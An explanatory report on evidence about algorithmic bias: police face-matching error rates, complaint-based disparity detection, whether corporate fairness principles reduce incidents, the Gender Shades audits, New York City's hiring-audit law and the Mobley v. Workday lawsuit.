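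Police also use different software to compare a photograph, for instance from a security camera, with the pictures in the Police National Database. Someone who wrongly appears among the possible matches will usually never hear of it. The evidence of bias in this software came from an official test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which became public in December 2025. The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a possible match. At a lower setting of the match threshold, it found:

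| Person in the photograph | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In 10,000 such searches for each group, the software would return a wrong match for 4 white people, 400 Asian people and 550 Black people. Among Black people, the rate of wrong matches is about 25 times as high for women as for men.

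Government officials had measured the disparity more than a year before it entered the public record. The *Guardian* reported that police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the match threshold to reduce it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the police leaders reversed the change after forces complained that they were losing leads.

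The test measured a disparity but didn't establish how many people it had harmed. An officer is supposed to check each possible match, so many of the errors may have had no consequences. AIID might also classify the test as an "issue". The count of incidents would then include Thompson's single stop but leave out the test, which is the strongest evidence of bias.

### Turning complaints into evidence

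An official test needs someone with access to the system. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find disparities from the complaints of the people affected. The method needs a separate database for each system, where anyone who thinks the system harmed them can file a report. The proposal is not about news-based collections like AIID.

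The idea is to compare two shares for each group. One is the group's share of everyone who used the system, and the other is its share of the reports. The method flags the group if

share of reports > β × share of users

where β is a number that the database's operator chooses. If β is 2 and women over 50 make up 10% of the retailer's applicants, the method flags them once there is strong evidence that they file more than 20% of the complaints.

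Reports arrive one at a time, and an operator who runs an ordinary statistical test after each one will eventually get a false alarm. One of the methods that Dai and colleagues use avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. For example, an operator might start with £1 and bet that women over 50 file more than 20% of complaints. Each complaint from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group files exactly 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet makes no money on average and the stake is unlikely to grow large. If the group files 40%, the stake typically grows by about 7% per complaint.

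The operator flags the group when the stake passes a fixed limit, which is the number of groups divided by the acceptable risk of ever wrongly flagging any group. With 29 groups and a 10% risk, the limit is £290, and a group that files 40% of complaints would typically reach it after about 80. The actual method also adjusts the size of the bets as data accumulates.

### Who complains?

A group may be over-represented because the system harms it more often or because its members are readier to complain. The two effects multiply:

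share of reports ÷ share of users = relative harm × relative reporting

Relative harm is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. If women over 50 are 10% of applicants and file 30% of complaints, relative harm multiplied by relative reporting is 3. If they file at most 1.5 times as many complaints per harm as the average applicant, the tool harms them at least twice as often as average. If they file three times as many per harm, the figures are consistent with no disparity in harm.

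The method can also miss real harm, and this error is harder to see. If a tool harms members of a group twice as often as other people, but they are half as likely to report the harm, the group files its expected share of complaints and the method doesn't flag it. This could easily happen to people who distrust the authorities or don't speak the local language well.

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports in the order an American government database received them in 2021 and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β at 2, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Later research confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk, but apparently used more data. Hindsight gave the test some help, because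 Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis. In 2021, investigators would have had to learn of the possible link from individual case studies.

Their second test used American mortgage applications from 2019. The Markup, a news organisation, had found in this data that approval rates differed by race, even among financially similar applicants. Dai and colleagues looked at three of the largest lenders and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a denial as harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income. Nobody had collected complaints, so they simulated them from the real denials, under three assumptions about who complains. The table gives averages for the betting method.

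| Who complains | Complaints needed, β = 1.2 | Relative harm of flagged group | Complaints needed, β = 1.8 | Relative harm of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone whom a lender denied | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The method found groups that lenders had denied unusually often, even when most complaints came from people whose denials didn't count as harm. It needed fewer complaints in that case, but the groups it flagged at the higher setting had suffered less. A higher β picks out more severe disparities but can take many more complaints, so Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and raising it.

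A faster test in the same experiment was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and complaints coming mostly from people with poor finances, it flagged groups after an average of 271 complaints, even though their relative harm was only 1.05. These groups were over-represented among the complaints, which is what the test is designed to detect, but lenders had treated them only slightly worse than average.

The retailer could easily count applicants by sex and age and give them somewhere to complain. It would also need to know how often wrongly rejected applicants in each group complain, which can't be learned from the complaints alone. One way would be to have experienced managers reassess a random sample of rejected applicants, then check how many of those the tool wrongly rejected had complained. A sample large enough to give a usable reporting rate for each group would also provide a direct estimate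 of the disparity.

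## Do organisations that state fairness goals have fewer reported bias incidents?

The answer is unknown because, as of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare bias incidents in organisations or systems with and without a stated fairness goal. The nearest evidence comes from research on the risks companies disclose to investors, the warnings developers attach to their models, and the companies that publish AI principles. Nearly all of this research lacks either a count of incidents or a comparison group of organisations.

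Most of this evidence also concerns commitments weaker than an explicit fairness goal, such as a general promise to be fair. Proof that such promises achieve nothing would not show whether an explicit goal works, such as a 3-point limit on the gap in interview rates.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US securities regulator must describe in their filings the risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies had mentioned the kinds of AI harm they were later involved in. They collected 9,001 incidents of all kinds from the three databases described in the previous section, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, including discrimination. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed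 closely with a human's.

For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event:

| When the company mentioned this type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

For discrimination, privacy and a few other types of risk, companies had mentioned the risk neither before nor after the incident in 55–64% of cases, depending on the type. The figure was 33% for system failures, such as a crash involving a self-driving feature, and 98% for harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

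Companies almost never started mentioning the risk of discrimination after an incident. In 82 discrimination incidents, the company had not mentioned the risk beforehand, and it mentioned it afterwards in only one of them.

Companies have since become much more open about one kind of bias. Allmendinger and colleagues looked separately at discrimination and toxic content that affected whole groups of people without causing economic harm. This would include a chatbot that insults an ethnic group, but not a lender that wrongly rejects members of that group, since that causes economic harm. Companies failed to mention the risk in 85% of these incidents before 2024, but in only 3% since then.

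The companies' own incidents don't seem to explain the change. Across all risk types, the researchers counted 972 occasions when a company began to disclose a risk, and only 6% of these came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. Since 94% came in 2023 or later, companies seem to have started writing about AI risks at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

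### Why disclosing a risk is different from having a goal

In August 2018, Microsoft warned investors that datasets for its AI "may be insufficient or contain biased information". A study listed under November 2018 in the AI Incident Database found that Microsoft's face-analysis service rated Black basketball players as showing more negative emotions than white players. Microsoft added nothing on the subject in its next quarterly filing.

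Microsoft had described the risk correctly, but a warning to investors doesn't commit a company to reducing the risk. It mainly protects the company from accusations that it hid the risk. A company could disclose a risk of discrimination without setting a fairness goal, or set a strict goal and consider the remaining risk too small to mention.

Companies may also disclose a risk because they are especially exposed to it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose these risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. This suggests that the early disclosures had been informative because the most exposed companies made them. Similarly, if the companies with the riskiest hiring tools are the most likely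 to set fairness goals, they could have more incidents than other companies even if the goals help.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure can reduce harm when it covers results. Injuries at US mines fell after mine operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to another study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. A comparable disclosure for a hiring tool would be a published record of its interview gaps, which is much more demanding than a sentence about possible bias.

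### Why incidents alone can't give a rate

The filings study includes only incidents, so it can't show how often incidents happen. If a researcher collects 100 bias incidents and 60 happened at companies with a fairness goal, whether the goals look helpful depends on how many systems those companies run. The table assumes 10,000 systems in total.

| | Companies with goals run 8,000 systems | Companies with goals run 4,000 systems |
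|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 1,000 systems, with a goal | 7.5 | 15 |
| Incidents per 1,000 systems, without a goal | 20 | 6.7 |

The same 100 incidents could therefore mean that companies with fairness goals have less than half the incident rate of other companies, or more than twice. Incident databases don't record how many systems each company runs or which systems caused no incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which maps recorded incidents to the provisions of several regulatory regimes, has the same limitation.

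The filings study also covers only companies registered with the regulator, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no such company. Courts and welfare offices don't file with the regulator, so a case like Amsterdam's could not appear among the 1,901.

### Warnings on model cards

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes an AI model, including its intended uses and limits. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections still contained the site's unfilled template. 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, described any risks.

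The researchers used a language model to sort the 37,401 risks on these cards, and did the same for 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database:

| | Share of risks on model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limits of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |

These figures are shares of two different totals, so they don't show that developers' worry about bias prevents it. A rise in deepfake scams, for example, would lower the 27% even if bias incidents stayed just as common. The 27% is also probably too low, because bias is harder to notice than a scam.

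The 44% is also a poor measure of developers' concern. About 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, perhaps often because a developer had adapted someone else's model and kept its card. The figure therefore depends heavily on the wording of a few popular cards. Some warnings, such as that a model "makes mistakes", are also too vague to act on.

Testing the warnings would require matching each model to its own incidents, which Rao and colleagues didn't do. Even with that matching, a model with a detailed warning might have more incidents simply because more people use it. In their sample, models whose cards had original risk sections averaged about 118,500 downloads.

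### Who publishes AI principles?

Comparing companies with and without fairness goals requires deciding which companies have them. Even for general AI principles, estimates of how many companies have adopted them vary widely.

*Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) surveyed AI start-ups in early 2021, and 58% said they had a set of AI principles. *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) looked at 8,734 firms that held AI patents or advertised AI jobs, and found published principles at 125 of them (1.4%). *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) reports that 48% of a later sample of 1,000 companies disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines, and that 71% of those included principles such as ethical or trustworthy AI. That is about 34% of the whole sample.

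Some of this variation comes from the methods. The start-ups could count an unpublished document, while Ahmed and Jia accepted only official English-language web pages, so the same company could have principles under one definition but not the other. Only 6% of the start-ups replied to the survey, and those with principles were probably more willing to answer questions about them. The samples also differ in date and type of company.

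Firms publish principles for reasons besides preventing harm. Ahmed and Jia found that firms advertising more AI jobs for people with doctorates were more likely to have principles, after accounting for size, revenue and research spending. The number of AI patents a firm held made no clear difference. They argue that AI scientists care about responsible AI and are scarce enough to insist on it, so firms adopt principles partly to recruit them. Among the start-ups, those that shared data with a large technology company were about 23 percentage points more likely to have principles. Large companies may prefer partners that have principles, or may pass on their own norms.

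*Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021) compared the principles of 19 companies that develop AI, and all 19 mentioned fairness, bias or inclusion. Mentioning fairness therefore does little to distinguish a company from its competitors.

In *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell reviewed the financial, sustainability and AI reports of 50 companies for the non-profit Partnership on AI. Reports from 80% of the technology companies and 48% of the others mentioned fairness or bias, but the reports often lacked any quantitative metrics. An outsider couldn't use such reports to tell a company with a 3-point limit from one with only a general statement about fairness.

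### Do companies act on their principles?

Some start-ups act on their principles even when this means giving up business or data, which young companies need to survive. Bessen and colleagues had full data on 160 start-ups, of which 93 had principles. Because of those principles, 37 firms said they had turned down business, 33 had stopped using some of their training data and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half of the firms with principles had done at least one of these things.

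But Bessen and colleagues asked about these sacrifices only at firms with principles. A start-up without principles might also refuse a customer it found distasteful, and the figures wouldn't include it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the sacrifices might have happened anyway. Their survey also covered ethics in general, including privacy, and didn't measure whether any product became fairer or caused fewer incidents.

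Larger companies have a mixed record. De Laat looked for evidence of action at the 19 AI companies with their own principles and at five others that had joined the Partnership on AI, whose members commit to shared principles. By early 2021, 14 of the 24 had announced no concrete steps to govern their AI, such as an ethics board. Half had produced no training materials or software for putting the principles into practice. Google, Microsoft and IBM had done the most, training staff and releasing free tools for measuring and reducing bias. De Laat relied on what companies had published in English, so may have missed internal work and couldn't determine how often the three companies used the tools on their own products.

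Employees don't always see the rules they are supposed to follow. In Fowler's data, 76% of companies with an AI strategy reported that managers oversaw it, but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed about a year after the first companies, scored lowest at 13%.

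The scores measure almost nothing about bias. The seventh commitment has "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination" in its title, but Wang and colleagues took their indicators from the text beneath it, which mentions other things. They checked whether companies empowered safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. A company could get full marks on all four and still sell a hiring tool that rejected most women. The researchers blame the commitments' vague wording and recommend that future ones specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also gave credit only for public evidence, although the companies had mostly not promised to publish any, so a low score may reflect secrecy.

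### Claims from consultancies

The most direct claims that principles reduce problems come from firms that sell advice on AI governance.

In an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, EY (2025) found that biased outputs had harmed 53% of the companies. Companies with a clear set of responsible-AI principles had experienced "30% fewer risks" than those without, according to EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*

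This figure comes closer than any other published one to answering the question, but it is weak evidence. The executives, who all had some responsibility for AI, reported both their companies' principles and their companies' problems. An executive who wants the company to look well run has a reason to overstate its principles and understate its problems. Executives may also not know enough to answer accurately. When EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right.

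The 30% also appears to refer to kinds of problem, such as breaking regulations or missing sustainability targets, rather than individual incidents. The published results don't show whether biased outputs in particular were rarer at companies with principles, and they report no adjustment for differences between the companies. Most of the companies had already adopted most of the measures EY asked about, so those without principles were probably a small and unusual group.

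The consultancy BCG makes a similar claim in *Responsible AI Is About More than Avoiding Risk*, based on a study with MIT Sloan Management Review. It reports that companies that expand their responsible-AI programmes before expanding their use of AI have nearly 30% fewer AI failures, and notice the failures sooner. A company that checks its systems would plausibly notice failures sooner. But a company that expands its programme first may be more careful in general, and might have had fewer failures even without the programme. "Failures" also covers much more than bias.

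PwC's figure is larger but comes from simulated companies. In *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI*, Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo (2025) simulated companies that spent an extra 10% of their AI budget on responsible AI, and found that this cut the chance of an incident by up to half. One of the simulation's 22 variables was how effective responsible AI is, so the result depends partly on what they assumed about its effectiveness.

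Reported incidents are so rare that a proper study would be hard. One estimate is that about a million organisations use AI. The AI Incident Database received 233 incidents in 2024, so roughly 0.02% of organisations had a reported incident that year. (The same analysis multiplies this rate by 100 to allow for unreported incidents.) If a fairness goal halved the reported rate, a researcher would need more than 200,000 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. A study of bias would need even more, because bias incidents are only a fraction of the total. Studying only large companies, which have more incidents each, would reduce the number required but make it harder to separate the effect of fairness goals from that of other differences between the companies.

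### What else could explain a difference?

If someone collected the data and found that companies with fairness goals had more or fewer reported bias incidents, several other differences between the companies could have produced that result.

The most obvious confounder is company size. A large company with 500 systems, 2% of which cause a bias incident, has 10 incidents, while a small company with 20 systems and a 5% rate has one. If only the large company has a fairness goal, the goal will be associated with ten times as many incidents, even though the large company's systems are less than half as likely to cause one. In the filings study, five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. All but Tesla were on de Laat's list of companies committed to AI principles, if Google is counted as Alphabet and Facebook as Meta. A simple count would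 therefore make it look as if commitment to AI principles led to more incidents.

Dividing incident counts by the number of systems would help, but some systems affect many more people than others. A tool that thousands of employers use can harm far more people than one that a single shop uses, yet a lawsuit over it, such as the case against the hiring-software company Workday, may enter a database as one incident. The number of people each system scores would be a better denominator, but companies seldom publish it.

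Press attention could also create a link between goals and reports. Journalists write more about famous companies, which are also more likely to have published principles, and a failure is more newsworthy at a company that had promised to avoid it. Incident databases also over-represent English-speaking companies, and de Laat searched only for principles in English, as did Ahmed and Jia. A Korean company with a fairness goal and a poor record could therefore be missing from both the databases and the searches. Within a company, a goal that leads to more checking can raise the number of reports while harm falls, as in the reporting model in the previous section.

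The comparison is also difficult because some companies adopt principles after a scandal. Google introduced its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone images for the Pentagon. If companies often do this, those with the worst records will be the most likely to have principles, even if the principles reduce bias.

Comparing each company with its own past doesn't fully solve this. A company might average two reported bias incidents a year, with the number varying by chance. If it announces a fairness goal after a bad year with five, it can expect two the next year, a fall of 60%, even if the goal does nothing. A researcher would need to see how far the numbers fell at similar companies that also had a bad year but set no goal.

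Law and industry could also explain a difference in incidents. A bank may set a fairness goal because regulators examine its lending, and those examinations may prevent discrimination whether or not the bank has a goal. Fowler reports that companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa tend to publish AI policies more often than companies elsewhere, probably because of the EU's AI Act. If those companies had fewer incidents, the law could be the reason.

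It might be better to compare systems within one company. If a retailer set a fairness goal for its hiring tool in a randomly chosen half of its regions, the two groups of regions would be alike in size, law and publicity. LinkedIn tested its ranking in much this way. Even a large retailer would have too few public incidents to compare, so it would have to measure disparities or wrongful rejections directly, which would be more useful anyway because it would measure harm instead of publicity.

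### Ethics washing

Critics suspect that many companies publish AI principles mainly to look good, a practice usually called ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing. De Laat describes a further suspicion that companies hope their promises will persuade governments not to regulate them.

The case for this view is fairly strong. Principles are easy to publish and help with recruitment, and most are too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken them. More than half of the companies de Laat studied had announced no change in how they govern their AI. If principles usually led to action, we would also expect more evidence of it by now. A larger analysis of public information on nearly 3,000 companies found that 72% conducted no assessments of their AI's impact, according to Thomson Reuters. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in practice*, which covers the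 same project, reports that 44% of companies had an AI strategy but only one in ten had publicly committed to a governance framework.

Defenders reply that principles have to come first. A retailer is unlikely to pay for quarterly counts of how many men and women it interviews until its managers agree that unequal treatment is their problem, and a written principle gives employees something to cite when they object to a product. Google withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in October 2018, saying in part that the work might conflict with its new principles. That decision concerned military work, not bias, but it shows that principles can cost a company money. De Laat concludes that the charge of mere ethics washing doesn't apply to Google, Microsoft and IBM, given how much they had invested in new tools.

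De Laat also found that about ten of the companies publicly supported government regulation of AI, mostly for high-risk uses. This counts against the idea that they all published principles to avoid regulation, although a company can support regulation in general and still lobby for rules it could easily meet.

The two sides may be describing different companies. Either kind of company could publish a principle, so publishing one is poor evidence of what a company will do next. It would be more informative to check whether the company later moved to a stronger kind of goal, by naming a metric, building it into a system or monitoring it in use. De Laat's search covered companies at a single point in time, when many of their principles were only a few years old, so it couldn't distinguish slow starters from companies that never intended to act. Repeating the search now on the same 24 companies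 would help to tell them apart.

A company can also reduce its work on fairness after publishing its principles. Ahmed and Jia note that many firms cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs. The principles can stay on the website after the people responsible for them have gone, so a researcher who recorded only the publication date would still count the company as having a fairness goal.

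## Do outside audits, laws and lawsuits reduce bias more than stated goals do?

Companies often adopt a fairness goal when journalists, regulators or courts are already pressing them to change. If their systems then become fairer, the pressure may have caused the improvement and the goal may have added little. The best before-and-after evidence of the effect of such pressure comes from an audit of face-analysis software.

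### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Darker-skinned people made up as little as 5.4% of some common sets of test photographs, so the researchers built their own set from photographs of members of parliament, of whom 46% had darker skin and 45% were women. All three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

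The researchers sent their paper, *Gender Shades*, to the three companies in December 2017 with the company names left out. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test that August for *Actionable Auditing* and added Amazon and Kairos.

| | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
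| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The gap is the difference in error rate between the best-served and worst-served of four groups, defined by sex and by lighter or darker skin. At the three companies in the first audit, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. No group's error rate rose, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making their products worse for anyone. Overall errors fell too, so all three products had been well below the fairness-accuracy frontier.

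The audit probably caused much of this improvement. All three companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced theirs. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as the three audited companies had a year earlier. But nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The comparison is also very small, with three companies in one group and two in the other.

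The dates help separate the effect of pressure from that of stated goals. IBM released its new version 66 days after it received the paper and did not publish its AI principles until three months later, so the principles can't explain the improvement. The release came two weeks after the *New York Times* article, so IBM must have started work before the article appeared, either because it expected the publicity or had already planned an update. Microsoft, by contrast, announced an AI ethics committee in March 2018 and updated its product in June, so either the audit or the committee could have mattered.

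How much IBM improved depends on how the error rate is measured. IBM reported a rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. A company that chooses its own threshold can make a gap look much smaller, which is one reason to have outsiders measure it.

The companies may also have prepared for the test. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the published paper explained how to build a similar set. A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), eases this concern somewhat, because it used a different set of photographs and found that companies with a previous public audit still had smaller disparities. Amazon also released an update after the follow-up named it.

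However, the same audit found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in guessing sex, the task on which both had faced public audits. Companies may therefore fix only what outsiders have measured. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on another task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False positive rates for Asian and African American faces were 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

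That second task is closer to what police do with face recognition, and mistakes there can lead to a wrongful stop or arrest. A product that guesses sex more accurately doesn't prevent such mistakes. The audit may have reduced harm indirectly, since civil-rights groups and Amazon shareholders cited it in campaigns against police use of the technology. In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft refused to sell the technology to police until a national law governed it. Protests over racism that summer were the more immediate cause, so it's hard to know how much the audit contributed.

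The fix also created a new problem, because IBM collected photos of faces from the photo site Flickr to make its training data more varied and did so without the consent of the people pictured.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers in the city that use automated tools to screen job applicants or employees for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell the people they screen that they use the tool.

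The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as follows:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most favoured group

The retailer's tool sends 30% of men and 22% of women to interview, so the ratio for women is 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73. That fails the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the retailer can post the ratio on its website and keep using the tool. It could do the same if the ratio were 0.40 or fell every year. An employer complies by publishing the figures, whatever they are, although early press coverage described the law as making companies prove that their hiring software wasn't racist or sexist.

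A rejected applicant could still cite a posted ratio of 0.40 in a lawsuit against the retailer under a different law.

The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 50 could have perfect ratios. They compare how often groups are successful, not whether the tool picks good candidates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool quite differently.

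An employer can also conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists the three ways a tool can meet this test:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
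- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors.

If the retailer's recruiters give the score the same weight as work experience, the retailer can argue that it needs no audit. Outsiders can hardly check the weighting, because they would have to know how the recruiters decide.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some don't use this kind of hiring tool and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Employers whose tools have poor ratios have the most to gain from deciding this, so the posted audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

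*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society institute and Consumer Reports examined the law from the perspective of job applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, job seekers can't realistically be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

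### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The department mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

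The department had also reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. That count probably still understates how often employers break the law, because it leaves out any employer that should have published an audit and didn't.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had received very few complaints and had never looked into why. Applicants often don't know that software rejected them, and those who do know might not have got through when they phoned to complain. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study the low number of complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

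That may be changing. The department has had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, for most of 2026, and it also has more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's note to clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among the areas the department is watching. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

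Stricter enforcement would produce more audits but not necessarily less bias. A researcher would need impact ratios for the same tools over several years to find out whether the tools were becoming fairer. The law's yearly audits could provide those ratios if employers kept posting them, but an employer whose ratio fell could stop posting and claim that its recruiters now gave the score less weight.

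### Mobley v. Workday

A discrimination lawsuit can make a company pay damages for a gap that an audit law only requires employers to measure. The leading American case over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software screened him out of jobs at many companies. Because Workday supplies the software but employers use it, the plaintiffs argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The case now includes allegations of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

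Workday's published principles for responsible AI include fairness, but a published principle is the weakest of the four kinds of goal. The lawsuit doesn't show that the principles failed, since the allegations may be wrong. Workday is also far more likely to be sued than a small supplier with no published principles, because more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a joint lawsuit that people have to opt into. The plaintiffs' lawyers could then notify other applicants, and more than 15,000 people have joined. The approval didn't decide whether any of them had suffered discrimination. A federal judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

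By September 2026 the plaintiffs were also seeking approval for a class action, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 reported that year in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. A class action generally includes everyone who fits its definition, so it could cover millions of people. On 10 November Workday opposed this request and also asked the judge to break up the age collective. If she does break it up, the 15,000 people in it would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few people would do that over a rejected job application. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

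Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on. It also argues that, for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the features ever scored them.

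Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it looks because people join such a lawsuit after employers reject them, so their statements would describe rejections even if the features were badly biased. Suppose 4% of older applicants get an interview with the features off and 2% with them on. The features would have halved their chances, yet almost every older applicant at either kind of employer would still report a rejection. A useful test would compare interview rates for older and younger applicants, with the features on and off.

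The plaintiffs haven't provided that test for age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data obtained for the case doesn't include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. Without age data, neither side has direct evidence.

The case also shows how a provider and a deployer can each blame the other, so that neither is held responsible. Workday says that employers make the decisions, and an employer facing a similar lawsuit might blame the software. Connecticut has partly addressed this problem. Since October 2026, employers there can't use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills. A similar rule for providers would make it harder for them to blame their customers.

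### What each kind of pressure makes an organisation do

The publicity from *Gender Shades* worked quickly, but conditions were favourable. Anyone could buy access to the three products, so the researchers didn't need the companies' permission. They also tested competitors on the same photographs, which let customers see that Microsoft's product was better than IBM's. New York's audits have neither advantage. Each employer hires its own auditor and posts the result on its own website, so applicants can't easily compare employers. Sumability's *NYC's AI auditing law offers lessons but lacks teeth* suggests a public register of all the audits, which would help.

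However, a legal duty to measure bias can cover systems that outsiders can't test, such as the retailer's hiring tool. New York's law only requires an employer to produce a number or find a reason it doesn't have to. The law would probably reduce bias more if it also set a maximum acceptable level, as the retailer does with its own 3-point limit.

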